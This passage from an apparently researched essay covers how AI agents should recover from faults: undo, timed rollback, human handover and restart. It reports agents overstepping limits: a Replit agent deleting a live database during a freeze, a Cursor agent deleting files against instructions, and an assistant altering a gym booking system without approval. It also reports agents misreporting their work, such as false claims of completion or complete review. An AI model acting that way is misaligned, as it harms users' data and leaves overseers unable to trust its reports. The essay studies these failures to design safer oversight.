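Atomix had less of an advantage in ordinary fault recovery. In a simulated shop where 30% of tool calls failed, it completed 17 of 30 tasks without leftovers or duplicates. Replaying from a checkpoint completed 16, and the other methods, including the saga, completed at most two. In a harder synthetic test, four agents competed over two orders while faults occurred. Atomix ended cleanly in only 65% of runs, close to three other methods (62–63%) and well above the saga (24%). Even with a transactional tool, an operator should expect some failures to need a person.

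In *UndoBench*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) studied the timing of faults. They ran each task once with a fault and once without, and counted recoveries only where the agent had succeeded without the fault. This avoids classing an agent as unable to recover when it couldn't do the task anyway. The table gives the recovery rates for two commercial models on four multi-step tasks.

| Method | Fault before the change | Fault halfway through | Change made, reply lost |
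|---|---|---|---|
| Retry without checking | 77% | 0% | 43% |
| Keys where services accept them | 77% | 0% | 46% |
| Local log of changes, then retry | 77% | 0% | 46% |
| Check, then retry | 77% | 26% | 75% |

A fault that occurs before the change needs no undoing, so all the methods did equally well on those. Half-finished changes were by far the hardest. The 26% comes entirely from one of the four tasks, where the agent could see that a new server already existed and carry on from there. Checking didn't help in the other three. In one, Git had left a lock file that the agent could not remove. In another, the check could not detect part of an upload, and in the third, a database held half of a new set of tables.

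Sah and colleagues conclude that detecting a problem is not enough if the agent has no permitted way to repair it. In a separate test with a key on every service, recovery from lost replies reached 97%. However, a key on each call can't complete a task that stopped between two calls.

UndoBench did not test snapshots or sagas, because remote payment and cloud services can't be copied from outside and its tools had no registered reverse actions. The zeros in the middle column therefore show how agents perform when nobody has prepared a way to undo their actions, which is probably common.

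### Changes that expire unless someone confirms them

A wrong setting on a router can cut off the very connection that an engineer would use to correct it. Network equipment has a remedy called the confirmed commit, which belongs to RFC 6241, a 2011 standard for configuring such devices. As Hansford (2013), in *RFC Errata*, quotes the standard, the device must revert the change if no confirmation arrives in time. Juniper's *Commit the Candidate Configuration Only After Confirmation Using NETCONF*, the documentation of a router manufacturer, gives a default of ten minutes. The procedure is short:

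1. The engineer sends the change and marks it as needing confirmation.
2. The device applies the change immediately and starts a timer.
3. The engineer checks that everything still works, and sends a confirmation.
4. If no confirmation arrives before the timer runs out, the device returns to its previous settings.

Nobody has to decide to undo the change, or even know that it failed. The device also reverts the change if the engineer's session ends early, unless the engineer has marked it to persist, according to a passage from the standard that Hansford quotes in a 2019 mailing-list exchange, *RFC 6241 Ambiguity*.

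A service could offer activations on the same terms, which would handle late commits fairly well. Suppose the activation call times out, the agent halts, and the service executes the call at 90 seconds, starting the ten-minute timer. The halted agent never confirms, so the customer becomes inactive again at 690 seconds. The service would have to delay the charge and the welcome message until the confirmation, since neither can be undone by letting the timer expire.

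#### When a timed rollback is better than a halt

A timed rollback is better than a halt when the old state is known to be safe and the new one may do harm for as long as it lasts. If an agent cuts off a router and then halts, the router stays cut off until somebody travels to the site. With a timer, it comes back within ten minutes. Timed rollback also suits unattended work at night, when a halt might last until morning.

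#### When it is dangerous

Undoing a change automatically when no confirmation arrives before a timer expires is dangerous if the old state is the harmful one. If an agent blocks a stolen password and the confirmation gets lost, the rollback unblocks the password and the thief can get back in. A rollback can also break other work that depends on the change. If an agent installs new software that converts the customer records to a new format, the old software may be unable to read them once it is restored. Or if the agent changes the encryption key at both ends of a link, and one end receives the confirmation while the other reverts, the link fails even though either key would have worked if both ends had used it.

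The confirmation call can also time out. If the agent gets no reply, the change may be permanent or about to be reversed, and the agent can find out which only by reading the state back after the deadline. The timer must also run longer than the check takes. If a search index lags by 120 seconds, a 60-second timer would reverse every good activation.

Making a second provisional change before confirming the first also causes trouble. The mailing-list message *Confirmed commit* (2013) describes an engineer who provisionally creates a setting with the value 20, then provisionally changes it to 30 before confirming. When the timer runs out, the standard doesn't make clear whether the device should go back to 20 or remove the setting. Under a correction proposed in *Errata Held for Document Update*, the confirmation may also contain new changes, which the device can't revert once the confirmation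 succeeds. An operator should therefore allow one provisional change at a time and have the harness send a confirmation with no new changes after the check passes.

### A rollback that spread the fault

Returning to the previous version after a bad software update is standard advice, but it made things much worse at the American stockbroker Knight Capital. No AI was involved, but the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) documents the sequence of events well.

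1. From 27 July 2012, Knight installed new code on the eight servers of its order router, which splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked.
2. The new code gave a new meaning to a flag on incoming orders. The same flag had once switched on an old function called Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but never removed.
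3. On 1 August, before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Nobody acted on them.
4. When trading began at 9:30, seven servers worked correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which kept sending orders after customers' requests had already been filled.
5. While looking for the cause, staff removed the new code from the seven working servers. The flag then started Power Peg on those servers too.

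In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It lost over $460 million, roughly $10 million a minute. The SEC does not say how much of the loss came from the fifth step. But if the router spread its orders evenly, the faulty code would have handled one order in eight before the rollback and every order after it.

The old version had seemed safe because nobody had been using the flag. The rollback restored the code, but incoming orders still carried the flag. The old code also no longer worked correctly, because in 2005 Knight had moved the counter that signaled when an order was complete and had not retested Power Peg. Power Peg behaved much like an agent that repeats an action because it never receives confirmation.

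Disconnecting the router would have stopped the losses even if nobody knew the cause. The SEC found that Knight had no clear guidance for its technical staff on when to do this. If staff had still wanted to try the rollback, they could have started with one server. The fault would then have affected two servers instead of eight, and comparing them with the other six might have revealed the cause.

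### Undoing and trying again

Halting is not always the best response to a failed repair. If the agent can undo its attempt exactly, it can try something else from the same starting point. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, built a set of agents on this principle to repair faults in cloud systems. Their rule is that a repair must not leave the system worse than it was. They measure how bad a state s is with a severity score:

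$$\mu(s) = w_1|A| + w_2|V| + w_3|L|$$

Here |A| is the number of active alerts, |V| the number of broken service promises, such as slow responses, and |L| the number of unhealthy machines. The weights w are positive, and a complete crash has infinite severity. The agent notes the state before its repair, runs at most 20 commands, and measures the severity again. The repair stands only if

$$\mu(s_{\text{after}}) \leq \mu(s_{\text{before}})$$

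If a repair leaves the severity higher than it was before, STRATUS reverses the commands, starting with the last. For example, moving work off a faulty machine may temporarily raise the severity from 12 to 18 before lowering it to 9, so STRATUS keeps the repair. If an update with a broken program raises the severity from 15 to 24 and then 30, STRATUS undoes the update to return the system to its earlier state, where the severity was 15.

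From this, Chen, Pan and colleagues prove that the severity between repairs is never above its starting value, however many repairs the agent makes. This is because each repair either ends with the severity no higher than when it began or leaves the state as it was. The proof assumes that only one agent changes the system at a time and that undoing restores the earlier state exactly. To meet the second condition, STRATUS refuses or replaces actions it can't reverse. For instance, instead of deleting a file, it moves the file to a backup disk.

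The researchers tested the value of undoing on 13 repair problems, using the model GPT-4o:

| Version | Problems solved | Average time | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undo and try again | 9 (69.2%) | 812 s | $0.88 |
| Try again without undoing | 3 (23.1%) | 1,222 s | $0.93 |
| One attempt only | 2 (15.4%) | 73 s | $0.16 |

Retrying without undoing was nearly useless because each failed repair left the system more damaged for the next. With only 13 problems, the gap of six could be chance, but a gap this large would arise only about one time in twenty if undoing made no difference. The result also fits Wu and colleagues' finding that repeated repairs can ruin good work. If the check detects a harmful repair and the agent can undo it exactly, the repair wastes only time.

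On a second benchmark, STRATUS solved 9 of 18 problems. In eight problems, however, it exploited artificial faults that disappeared when it restarted the affected programs. Chen, Pan and colleagues acknowledge that this might not work on real faults. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of the field, nevertheless recommends the ability to roll back an agent's actions, basing this on STRATUS.

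The guarantee also has limits. The other agents don't see the brief rise from 15 to 30, but customers on a live system would experience it until the undo finished. The severity score covers only what the operators measure, so STRATUS would keep a repair that deleted a customer's order history if the deletion triggered no alert.

STRATUS works on systems whose settings are fully written down, so software can save the old settings and reapply them. In the customer task, an agent could safely undo and retry a status change in the same way, if no call were still pending and nobody else had changed the record. A charge or a message can't be exactly undone, so the agent should halt once the task includes either one.

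### Whether the agent should repair its own fault

The software writer Jack Vanlightly argues in *Remediation* that an agent may be the wrong choice to undo its own actions, even though it has the most detailed memory of them and can start at once. The central problem is an agent whose picture of the system no longer matches reality. The Gemini CLI agent that moved files to a folder that didn't exist is one example. The wrong picture that caused the damage also misleads the agent during the repair, so Vanlightly suggests keeping recovery in separate systems. These could include a log of every operation, older versions of the data, and backups that the agent can read but not change.

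In the essay's other case, from July 2025, SaaStr founder Jason Lemkin was using a coding agent made by Replit. The agent deleted the company's live database during a freeze, when it was supposed to change nothing. It then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible, but he tried one anyway and it worked.

*Nine AI coding agent incidents that ended with deleted data*, a 2026 article by Adversa AI, which sells security software for agents, adds that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. If Lemkin had believed the agent, that data might have been lost unnecessarily. An agent's claim that something can't be undone needs checking as much as its claim that something worked. The provider's documentation or support staff can usually settle the question, as Railway did for PocketOS.

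An agent may also do something that it can't reverse. In August 2026, Australian media reported on an AI assistant that a user had asked to book gym classes. According to the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), the assistant made unapproved changes in the booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse this. Even if the gym's staff could put the customer back, others might have moved up the list in the meantime. The STRATUS rule of refusing any action without a known reverse would have blocked the removal.

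Many agents wouldn't start a repair because they don't detect that one is needed. In Li's experiments, agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the episodes in which they created a duplicate. Other agents attempt repairs too readily. In one of Adversa AI's cases, a Cursor agent deleted about 70 files after being told not to run anything, then added further changes to the project's history to try to repair the damage.

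In STRATUS, software undoes failed attempts without a person. The component that does this follows a fixed procedure, undoing the recorded actions in reverse order, and a separate set of checks determines whether it should run. STRATUS is therefore not clear evidence for self-repair, and its design is close to what Vanlightly recommends.

Models can still help with recovery. In July 2026, a developer's agent running Claude Opus 5 accidentally emptied a live database and reported it without being asked. According to Adversa AI, the developer restored everything within hours, partly from backups and partly with another model's help. Of the nine incidents, three ended in full recovery, two in partial recovery and four in none. Adversa AI presumably chose striking cases, so these proportions are a poor guide to incidents in general. But in every case where the article explains how data was recovered,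 the recovery relied at least partly on copies the agent had not destroyed.

The harness should probably run prepared reversals from its own log, and the agent should only help find what needs reversing. For the customer activated by mistake, the harness can set the status back to inactive once no call is in flight. A person should arrange the refund and write the apology, since the apology is also a message that can't be unsent.

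## Handing over to a person and restarting

A halted agent often can't tell whether the customer will still become active. Someone with access to the activation service may be able to, but they need to know which call to look for.

### What to hand over

The agent's report should state what it attempted, the identifier or idempotency key it sent, and what each readback returned and when. It should also state what is unknown, what may still be in flight and what the harness has contained. Suppose the activation service accepts no key and publishes no time limit. The report might then look like this:

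| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Action | Activate customer 4172. This call also opens a paid subscription. |
| Sent | Once, at 09:14:00. Request ID act-7731, no idempotency key. |
| Reply | None. The harness stopped waiting at 09:14:30. |
| Readbacks, main database | 09:14:35, 09:16:35 and 09:19:35: status inactive, no activation date, no subscription. |
| Unknown | Whether the service received the call. |
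| May still be in flight | Request act-7731. |
| Contained | Since 09:19:36 the harness has blocked the agent's writes to customer 4172 and held the welcome message. The run has no subagents or scheduled jobs. |
| Please find out | Has the service carried out act-7731? If not, can it still do so? |
| Do not | Send the activation again or create a second record. |
| Answer needed by | 22:00 today. The billing run at midnight charges every open subscription. |
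| Evidence | Log of run 58, entries 12 to 19. |

A report that said only "activation failed" would be quicker to read, but a colleague might then activate the customer by hand, which could open the second subscription that the agent halted to prevent.

A report also needs a recipient. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026), a draft standard from the company Brightbeam AI, treats a handoff as a structured record that the receiver has to accept. Otherwise an agent could post its report in a busy chat channel and count the case as handed over when nobody has read it. An addendum to the Australian Government's AI technical standard requires agencies to make a human accountable for an agent's decisions and calls for documented escalation pathways.

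### Why the report needs logs

The harness should fill in most of the report from its own log, because agents' accounts are unreliable. In Li's experiments, each agent ended its work by submitting a status, a short summary and a list of operations whose outcome it considered uncertain. Agents gave the status "completed" in 90% of the episodes that produced a duplicate. In 80% of these 1,279 episodes they also listed nothing as uncertain, so a person reading the report would have had no reason to check.

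Many of these agents couldn't have known about the duplicate. Li's figures imply that roughly five in six duplicates came from late commits and double deliveries. A double delivery gives the agent no sign of trouble, but a late commit follows a timeout, so the agent could at least have listed that call as uncertain.

Agents also misreport their own actions, even though their prompt contains a record of them. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) had twelve models review sets of files and report how they had scoped the review. A program then searched the tool results for text from each file. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent had not seen any distinctive line of at least one file, although all the files would have fitted into the model's context.

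A language model judged from the wording that 52.8% of the reports from these incomplete runs falsely claimed a complete review and another 27.5% did not mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed to have read everything missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had read everything.

These were file reviews with no live system, so the rates may not carry over to failed checks. In the sample report, the equivalent error would be listing a readback at 09:19:35 that never happened. The harness can prevent this by copying the readings from its log into the report. The model can still suggest a cause, in a field that the harness labels as the model's interpretation.

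The harness's log has gaps too. If a call is delivered twice, the log contains one call and one success, but the service has opened two subscriptions, so the person also has to check the service's own records. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* gives some evidence that a second observer helps. In a telecom setting where a simulated user could also check the system, false claims of success made up 3% of failures, compared with nearly half where only the agent could check. This was the only setting of its kind, so something else about it may explain the difference.

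### Asking a person

Agents in Li's experiments mostly asked for help only when they could not read the result themselves. Frontier models asked the simulated operator in 87% of the episodes where they had no way to read back the result and the service had carried out the call or would do so later. When the service carried out the call late, GPT-6 Sol asked in only 12% of episodes, and in 3% when it had been told that Li's guard would check before any identical retry.

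Li describes two runs in which an agent had to announce a software release on LinkedIn. In both runs, the call timed out and the post appeared 90 seconds after the agent had sent it. Claude Opus 5.5 listed the recent posts, did not find the announcement and posted it again, which produced a duplicate. GPT-6 Astra also listed the posts, but then asked the operator instead of posting again, so the announcement appeared once. Both agents reported the task as "completed".

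Telling agents to ask may not be enough. In one condition, Li added five sentences of advice to the prompt, including an instruction to escalate or report uncertainty if the agent couldn't confirm the outcome of an irreversible action. Average operator time per episode fell from 0.6 to 0.3 simulated minutes. Duplicates stayed about the same for the two strongest of the four models and fell from 40% to 32% for the weakest.

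In *Act or Escalate?* (2026), the model must weigh the harm a wrong action could do against the time a person would spend on the decision. This works only if the model can estimate how likely it is to be wrong. Otherwise it may be overconfident and act when it should escalate, or underconfident and hand over decisions it could handle. It is safer for the harness to send the request to a person automatically whenever the halting rule triggers.

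#### What the person can see

Li's operator knew the true outcome of every call that had returned an error, and it answered truthfully after 15 simulated minutes. A real colleague may know less, because they may see only the customer record that the agent has already read.

When late calls always land after 90 seconds, such a colleague would still give the right answer, because the record is correct by the time they look. With Li's heavy-tailed delays, which range from 40 seconds to two hours, the share of calls still in flight after 15 minutes is

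$$\frac{\ln(7200/900)}{\ln(7200/40)} \approx 40\%$$

In those cases the colleague would read "inactive" and might well tell the agent to try again, which would cause the duplicate. The request should therefore go to someone who can look up the call itself, and should offer a fixed set of answers that leaves out "try again" because it is ambiguous.

| Answer about request act-7731 | What follows |
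|---|---|
| It has run | Check the record and the number of subscriptions, then send the welcome message |
| It has not run and never will | A new activation call is justified |
| It may still run | Stay halted, or have the service cancel it |
| I can't tell | Stay halted and ask someone with more access |

### When nobody replies

Li also tested an operator who never answered. Agents in the ordinary setup created duplicates in 26% of episodes, compared with 28% when the operator did answer. With the guard, the rate was 34% in both cases, but those agents asked for help in only 6% of episodes, so a missing answer could have had little effect on the rate. Li reports only duplicate rates for this test, not unfinished work, which is the more likely harm from an unanswered request.

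An unanswered request should leave the agent halted. Shahid and colleagues want systems to distinguish a deliberate "I should not decide this" from silence or a timeout. A person who declines to decide has read the request, so the harness should try someone with more authority. If nobody has answered, the request may not have reached anyone.

The draft also lets an agent attach a default answer to a question, which applies if nobody replies within a set time. This is reasonable if the default is to keep the welcome message on hold. With a default of "activate again after 30 minutes", the agent would treat a colleague's silence as approval to retry. At a service like Chargebee, where keys last 30 minutes, the key might also have expired by then.

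The harness can continue its readbacks in the meantime. If the customer becomes active at 11:20, the harness should add this to the report, because the person then only has to confirm that there is one subscription. If the customer stays inactive, more readbacks prove nothing without a known time limit.

The operator should also decide in advance whom the harness contacts next, and what it does if nobody has replied by the deadline. In the sample case, it might try the on-call engineer at 09:20 and a deputy at 10:20. If neither has replied by 22:00, the harness could leave customer 4172 out of that night's billing run. This is safe whether or not the activation call has run, and the company can still bill the customer the next day.

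### Resetting without restarting

Emergency stop buttons on factory machines stay engaged after someone presses them. Under the EU's Machinery Regulation of 2023, releasing the button must not restart the machine but "only permit restarting". Restarting normally requires a separate, deliberate action. Otherwise, a worker who released the button at one end of a production line could start the line while a colleague had a hand in the other end.

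A catalogue summary of *Safety of machinery* (2015), ISO's international standard for emergency stops, says the instructions must include inspecting the machine before the reset. *When the emergency stop is operated on a machine*, by the safety equipment maker Pilz, explains that a person may reset the stop only at the device where someone triggered it. This brings the person to where the trouble was.

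An agent needs two separate controls, one that lifts the block on its writes and another that starts a task. A chat interface can easily merge them. Suppose a colleague types "sorted, thanks" and the harness adds this to the prompt. If the message also lifts the halt, the model may next make a second activation call. The harness should keep refusing writes until someone uses the release control, then wait for a new task. Before the release, the screen could show the customer's current record and every call that is still open.

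A person doesn't have to release every halt. The Regulation lets machines in automatic mode restart without intervention if this creates no hazard. Similarly, a harness could release its own halt if the activation service confirmed that the call had run exactly once.

The comparison with machines fails in two ways. An emergency stop normally halts a machine within seconds, and a worker can see that it has stopped, but a halted agent's activation call may still be in a queue that nobody in the company can inspect. The Regulation requires stop controls to cover connected equipment that could be dangerous if it kept running, but the operator does not control a billing provider's servers. A worker can also check a machine's position before restarting it, whereas an agent restarts from a conversation that may contain a false statement, such as "the activation failed".

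### Conditions for a restart

Before an agent resumes work, five conditions should hold:

1. Someone has identified the cause, or at least its limits. It may be enough to know that the activation service lost replies between 09:10 and 09:25 and has worked since.
2. A fresh readback, made after the last change by anyone, shows the state from which the task will resume.
3. Every call on the harness's list of open requests has either taken effect or can no longer do so. If one call remains open, the new task leaves that customer out.
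4. The agent has new credentials for a narrower task. They might allow it to activate customer 4172 during the next hour, but not to create or delete records.
5. The first action is small and reversible.

The agent should also restart in a new conversation. This removes the mistaken conclusions in the old one, but it removes the record of what the agent has already sent too, so the new prompt should list the earlier calls and their confirmed outcomes.

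For a batch of 40 customers, the agent could start with one whom nobody has tried to activate yet, and check that exactly one subscription exists. If something is wrong, it can cancel the subscription before the midnight billing run. Otherwise, it could activate five more customers, and then the rest. It should send the welcome messages only after all the activations are done.

One successful activation is weak evidence that the fault has gone. If 20% of calls still fail, a single call works four times out of five. Even ten in a row would all succeed about 11% of the time, and it takes 14 to bring this below 5%:

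$$0.8^{14} \approx 4.4\%$$

The main benefit of starting small is that a remaining fault affects one customer instead of 40.

### Power lines that restart themselves

Many power lines have a recloser, a switch that cuts the power when it detects a fault, waits briefly and turns the power back on. If the fault is still there, the recloser cuts the power again. According to *Electricity-caused fire*, a chapter in the final report of Australia's 2009 Victorian Bushfires Royal Commission, reclosers commonly try up to three times to restore power. They then lock out, and the power stays off until someone restores it manually. *Reclose Blocking Automated*, from the US Electric Power Research Institute, describes two or three attempts within about 30 seconds, after which the utility sends a crew. A software circuit breaker, by contrast, keeps testing the service by itself.

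The method normally works well because 70–75% of faults in a year are temporary. The recloser clears these within seconds, and without it customers would wait one to three hours for a crew.

On 7 February 2009, a day of extreme fire danger in Victoria, only 32% of the faults on one company's main network were temporary. At Kilmore East, a wire broke on a rural line that served 20 customers. The recloser turned the power back on three times, so the broken line arced for a total of 3.6 seconds instead of 0.2 seconds. The fire that followed killed 119 people. According to expert evidence to the Commission, the fire probably would not have started if reclosing had been off.

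The VBRC recommended switching off reclosing on single-wire rural lines for the six riskiest weeks of each fire season. Most of those reclosers need manual adjustment, so daily changes were impractical. On the larger 22-kilovolt lines, it recommended allowing one reclosing attempt on days when the authorities ban all fires. EPRI's *Reclose Blocking* explains that when reclosing is off, a fault leaves the line dead until a crew has assessed it, checked for fire and restored the power. Utilities in fire-prone parts of California now block reclosing by season. EPRI also describes newer systems that adjust to current conditions, such as wind and humidity, but these have no standard yet.

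An agent's retry limit could also depend on conditions. In the earlier illustration with 20% permanent faults, the first retry had a 40% chance of working. With 68% permanent faults, as on 7 February, the chance falls to 16%. An operator might therefore set the limit to zero while a provider reports an outage, or during a data migration.

The person who sets the limit may have a reason to set it too high. The Commission did not want to leave the decision solely to the power companies, because their financial incentives depended partly on reliable supply. A former manager at one of them testified that switching off reclosing was an easy decision for fire prevention, but that customer service was a reason to leave it on. A team whose managers count completed activations has a similar incentive to allow more retries.

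A recloser's attempts are safer than an agent's in one respect, because each one also tests whether the fault remains. The current shows the result as soon as the switch closes, and closing it again still leaves only one connected line. An agent that repeats an activation call learns little about the first call and may open another subscription. A recloser's three attempts therefore don't justify giving an agent three.
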